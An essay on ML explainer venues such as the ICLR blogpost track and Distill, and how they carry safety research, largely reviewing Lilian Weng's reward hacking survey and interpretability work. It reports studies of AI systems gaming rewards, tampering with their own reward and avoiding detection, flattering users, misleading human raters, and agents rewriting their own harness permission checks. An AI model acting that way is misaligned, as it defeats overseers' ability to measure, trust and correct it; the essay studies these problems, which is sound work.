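Authors had until 7 December 2025 to submit an anonymous post through GitHub. ICLR's *A more open process* explains that an automated system turned each submission into a public preview page with a layout based on Distill's. Reviewers read the preview and posted their reviews on OpenReview, a peer-review website. They weren't supposed to look through the file's history, which might reveal the author's name. *Reviewing Process*, the guidance for the 2025 edition, asked reviewers whether a post added significant value to the papers it cited and supported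 this with accurate, clear arguments. Authors heard the decision on 21 February 2026, and those with accepted posts could also present them as posters at the conference.

ICLR (2026) published 56 posts. Their estimated reading times average 33 minutes, slightly more than Lil'Log's, and range from 12 to 84. Some posts survey existing work, such as agents that operate computers or successive versions of FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention. Another gives a full derivation, which its author couldn't find written down anywhere, of a method for splitting text into pieces. But several posts present new methods or experimental results. Bubeck and colleagues had distinguished their track from Distill partly by its focus on other people's research, but the track has since drifted toward original research, as Distill did.

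One post in this format reran a published experiment, which surveys usually don't do. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code for an ICLR 2025 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The paper had concluded that RLHF can unintentionally teach models to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and prone to reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers intended. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment and reran it, they found no support for the paper's claims. This doesn't settle the paper's other experiments, but a summary based on the paper alone would have repeated its claims without mentioning the bugs.

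Like Distill, the track has to deal with conflicts of interest among insiders. Bubeck and colleagues had wanted to ban posts about work from the author's own institution. Under the 2026 rules, authors should declare such conflicts and reviewers decide whether the post is critical enough, but authors still may not use a post to advertise their own past papers. *Tracing the Principles Behind Modern Diffusion Models*, by Lai, Song and colleagues, explains how three approaches to diffusion fit together. Two of the five authors, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, developed one of those approaches. They are about as well qualified as anyone to explain it, but they would find it hard to be neutral about it.

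## How safety research reaches readers through these venues

Weng's surveys gather other people's published safety findings. Distill's articles on safety mostly presented new research or proposals, so they had to supply the evidence as well as explain it. A survey can repeat a paper's mistake or miss later work, while good illustrations can make a research article look more conclusive than its experiments are.

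### Weng's survey of reward hacking

Weng's *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how agents, systems that learn by trying to earn a numerical reward, can score highly without doing the task. Weng divides the ways this happens into two groups. In the first, the designers rewarded the wrong thing or forgot something, and the agent exploits the gap. In the second, reward tampering, the agent interferes with the mechanism that calculates the reward. Some researchers treat tampering as a separate problem, but Weng says she is using the broader definition of reward hacking.

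Weng probably stretches the term "reward hacking" too far by including goal misgeneralisation, where an agent learns the wrong goal from a good reward. In one video game, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. The agent learned to run right, and kept doing so when testers put the coin somewhere else. A designer who diagnosed this as reward hacking would look for a flaw in the reward and not find one. Moving the coin around in even a small share of the training games reduced the problem.

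Her bicycle example fits the definition better. An agent earned a reward for getting closer to its destination but lost nothing for moving away, so it could learn to ride in small circles. Earlier in the post, Weng describes a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues that prevents this, although she doesn't connect the two. Designers can safely add hints to a reward if each hint has the form

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

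where *s* is the agent's current situation, *s*′ is the next one, Φ is a score the designer gives each situation, and γ is a number, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the destination in metres, and γ is 1. Riding a metre closer earns one point and riding a metre away costs one, so a full circle earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that hints of this form never change which strategy is best, and that no other form guarantees this for every task.

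The result only protects against bad hints. Often the main reward is itself a rough substitute for what people want, and then a more capable agent can produce worse results. Weng describes experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who tested nine flawed rewards across four environments. The more capable agents generally earned at least as much of the flawed reward but did worse by the designers' real standard. This happened even where the two measures were positively correlated, so checking beforehand that they usually agree isn't enough.

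Language models have this problem because developers often train them with RLHF, which relies on a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. Leo Gao and colleagues studied what happens when training pushes too hard on that prediction. They used a large reward model to represent the truth and optimised against smaller ones. For a simple method that generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, they found that the true reward roughly follows

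*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.1 for β, the true reward climbs to 2.5 when *d* is 5 and is back to zero when *d* is 10. The smaller model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score wouldn't know when to stop.

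Weng's other examples include assistants that agree with users' mistaken beliefs, and models that favour their own answers when grading. She also covers hacking that happens after training. In one experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement, which also made them more toxic. The model's weights weren't changing, so a better training reward wouldn't directly have fixed this.

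In the section on generalisation, Weng considers whether a model that learns one kind of hack will try others. Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that they could game, starting with political flattery. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward in a task they hadn't trained on. Weng adds that this was rare. A model trained on the full series changed its reward and avoided detection less than once in a thousand attempts.

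Weng calls her section on mitigations a light review. It begins with ten ideas from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, such as capping the reward or isolating the agent from the system that calculates it. In decoupled approval, a later proposal, people judge an action chosen separately from the one the agent takes, so that the agent's action can't corrupt its own feedback. The results on detection are discouraging. Pan and colleagues tested several detectors, and none scored above 60% in every environment, where guessing would score 50%. Weng therefore called for more research on practical mitigations, especially for language models, and hoped to write a post about them soon, but her next three posts were on other topics.

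### Checking the survey and bringing it up to date

Weng accurately summarises the Denison study, reporting that retraining the model not to game the first two tasks made later tampering less likely. She leaves out two findings from the paper's abstract, that retraining didn't eliminate the tampering and that training the model to be harmless didn't prevent it. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues including Denison, also summarises the study. Its summary agrees with Weng's, but hers is more careful because it mentions how rare the tampering was.

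Weng also faithfully describes the 2024 paper by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues on how RLHF can teach models to mislead people. According to its abstract, RLHF increased the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming. But Chandna and colleagues found major bugs in the paper's code, and readers who rely on Weng's survey alone won't know that.

Weng's section on generalisation covers models that hack rewards during training, so its readers will also miss a 2025 finding by Hu and colleagues that training on documents about reward hacking can change how often a model does it, even if the documents contain no demonstrations. The team generated two large sets of documents, one describing a world in which Anthropic's model Claude always hacks its rewards and another in which it never does. Further training on the first set raised the largest model's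 rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while training on the second set instead lowered it to 3.5%.

Hu and colleagues describe their work as preliminary, and their setup exaggerated the effect by ending training with roughly 90 to 150 million tokens (short pieces of text) on one subject. Realistic further training removed the most serious behaviour, but some milder effects, such as flattery about politics, persisted in certain versions. These results give little reason to worry about explainers, since a single survey is a tiny amount of text and contains no claim that a particular model always cheats.

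Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have also changed reward hacking. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 forum post, argues that many recent hacks would have been too difficult for any model from before 2024. The author worries that training on tasks with loopholes could directly reward models for thinking about the limits of human oversight. The argument relies partly on personal experience with the models, but it fits the pattern Pan and colleagues found in much simpler agents.

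### New research in Distill

Distill's best-known safety-related work is in interpretability. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* (2017) examined what individual neurons respond to in a network that classifies photographs. The method starts with an image of random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect a chosen neuron, and changes the image slightly to make the neuron respond more strongly. It repeats these steps 2,560 times. According to Google Research's summary, the resulting pictures showed the network building up from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects.

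Unlike most diagrams in an explainer, these pictures are evidence. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting the dog, its fur or the grass it usually stands on. An image made from noise distinguishes between these possibilities, because everything recognisable in it is there to make the neuron respond.

But without constraints, the method finds noisy patterns that excite the neuron and look like nothing in real life. The authors therefore favoured images that still worked when shifted, rotated or resized slightly, and adjusted the calculation to reduce fine-grained noise. Stronger constraints make the pictures more realistic, but make it harder to tell what came from the network and what came from the constraint.

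A single picture can also mislead. One seemed to show that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the authors generated several different images for the same neuron, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur. Real photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon similar to fur in color and texture.

In March 2020 Distill began the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in which researchers tried to understand a single network neuron by neuron. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) opened the series with *Zoom In*, which made three deliberately speculative claims: that networks consist of understandable features, such as curve detectors; that the connections between features form circuits that people can read as algorithms; and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

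Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. Images optimised to activate these neurons show curves, as do the photographs that activate them most. The neurons also respond to artificial curves at the expected angles. When the researchers rotated a picture, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started. The other three arguments concern the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Drawn as a grid, the weights leading into a curve detector form a curve, and later neurons use its output to detect circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set the weights by hand according to their explanation and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. This is a tougher test than examining pictures, since a wrong explanation would probably have produced a detector that didn't work.

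Olah and colleagues admitted that curve detectors might occasionally respond to something else. Other neurons clearly have several meanings. One, which had already appeared as a puzzle in *Feature Visualization*, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight could stand for 25 different relationships. They also acknowledged that the evidence for the third claim was only anecdotal. Distill presented the whole thread as early, exploratory research and invited experts from neighbouring fields to comment.

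Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread applies the same approach to language models. In March 2025 it published a method for diagramming the steps a model takes in answering a single prompt, along with a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an intermediate step representing Texas. Replacing that representation with one for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. As with the hand-set weights, the diagram led to a prediction that the researchers could test by changing the network. The method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

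Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported in May that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether researchers can use the feature to steer the model's behaviour. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results at a lab meeting. In July, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) described a small set of internal representations that Claude can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing. If that is right, asking a model to explain itself can reveal only part of what it is doing.

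Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) is a different kind of Distill article because it proposes experiments on people. It starts from debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The method relies on honesty being the winning strategy, and whether it is depends on the judge. A good judge could follow arguments they would never have thought of, but a biased one might reward whichever debater exploits the bias better. Irving and Askell therefore suggest having people play all three roles and debate questions whose answers the experimenters already know.

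Irving and Askell had tried this informally. In one game, two debaters argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest debater usually won, but they didn't trust the result because a judge could ask both players to list details quickly, which is hard for a human liar but might not be for an AI. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. Letting judges ask questions fixed this in a second debate. Irving and Askell wanted human debaters because AI systems in 2019 couldn't argue well in ordinary language. AI systems now can, but how well people judge is still an empirical question.

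### Keeping the evaluator outside the loop

Weng returned to reward hacking in the July 2026 harness post. A self-improving system tries changes to its own harness and keeps the ones that raise its score, so a weakness in the scoring can influence every later version. The agent may fit the software tests that score it instead of solving the problem, or learn the weaknesses of a model that acts as judge. The harness also sets the agent's permissions, and a system that can rewrite its permission checks can in effect approve its own actions. Weng compares editing the harness to letting a program edit its own operating system.

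Weng argues that the evaluator and the permission controls should sit outside the loop that improves the harness. She would add tests that the system hasn't seen, audits of its activity and human review of important decisions. She thinks people should move to a higher level of oversight rather than drop out of the process. She leaves open how much of that oversight developers can automate.

One system in her survey, Self-Harness, already does part of this. The agent proposes limited edits, and a separate validation step accepts them only if performance doesn't fall on either the original tasks or a held-out set. But using the same held-out tasks to accept many edits gradually optimizes the system for those tasks too, so someone would need to replace them from time to time.

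Weng doesn't cite an experiment comparing evaluators inside and outside the loop, so this is a design principle rather than a finding. It seems sensible, but it mainly addresses reward tampering, the second group in her 2024 survey. An agent can still exploit a badly chosen score that it can't edit. Weng recognises this by listing weak evaluators as a separate unsolved problem, especially for qualities such as research taste that nobody knows how to measure well.

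### Evidence of influence

Alammar, Ruder and Karpathy have published much less on safety, and none of their best-known explainers is about it. The closest is probably Karpathy's "Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet" (2015), which shows how tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. Their guides presumably also help safety researchers, who need to understand Transformers too, but this influence is very hard to trace.

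People teach and discuss the work of Weng and Distill. A Princeton class used Olah and colleagues' article as a reading. An Oregon State University email, *Meeting topic for April 23*, invited an AI discussion group to talk about the Circuits thread. Slides on reward hacking from a 2025 course list Weng's survey first among their references. These examples show that teachers and students found the explanations useful, but there are too few to show how widely the explanations were used.

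Citations are harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues discuss two of the studies in Weng's survey and cite the original papers, as specialists normally should, so their citations don't show whether they read the survey. Counting every appearance of a post would be even less informative. Glama, a directory of AI tools, has a copy of Weng's post in a file of test data for document-conversion software, presumably for reasons unrelated to reward hacking.

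The best evidence that an explainer changed what researchers do comes from the Circuits thread. Within months, its public chat channel had over 300 members, and *Zoom In* thanks one of them for developing many of the ideas further. In a 2020 forum post, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger praised *Zoom In* for making concrete, testable claims that a field might build on, though he was not a complete outsider, since the article's acknowledgements include him. A whole team at Anthropic now does this kind of research, but Olah helped to found the company and brought the programme with him. The team's work shows that the ideas lasted, but it is weaker evidence that the articles won over people who would otherwise have worked on something else.

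The same difficulty applies to Irving and Askell's article. In OpenAI's companion post, they announced that the company was starting the experiments and hiring full-time social scientists. This changed what the lab did, but Irving and Askell worked there, so the article may have publicised a decision their colleagues had already made.

There is less evidence about whether Weng's call for work on mitigations had an effect. Researchers have paid more attention to reward hacking since 2024, but models also became better at it, which would have attracted attention anyway. Statements from researchers that her survey led them to the problem would be much better evidence than another citation.

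Weng has written about safety mostly while working for companies that build the systems she discusses. Her surveys of toxic language (2021) and attacks on language models (2023) date from her time at OpenAI, and in the second she credits her own team with much of the effort to make OpenAI's models safe by default. She published the reward hacking survey about two weeks after leaving OpenAI, and the harness post while at Thinking Machines Lab. She criticises RLHF, which OpenAI did much to popularise, but she introduces reward hacking partly as an obstacle to deploying more autonomous AI. A writer outside the industry might have spent more time on whether companies should deploy such systems before anyone has solved the problem.
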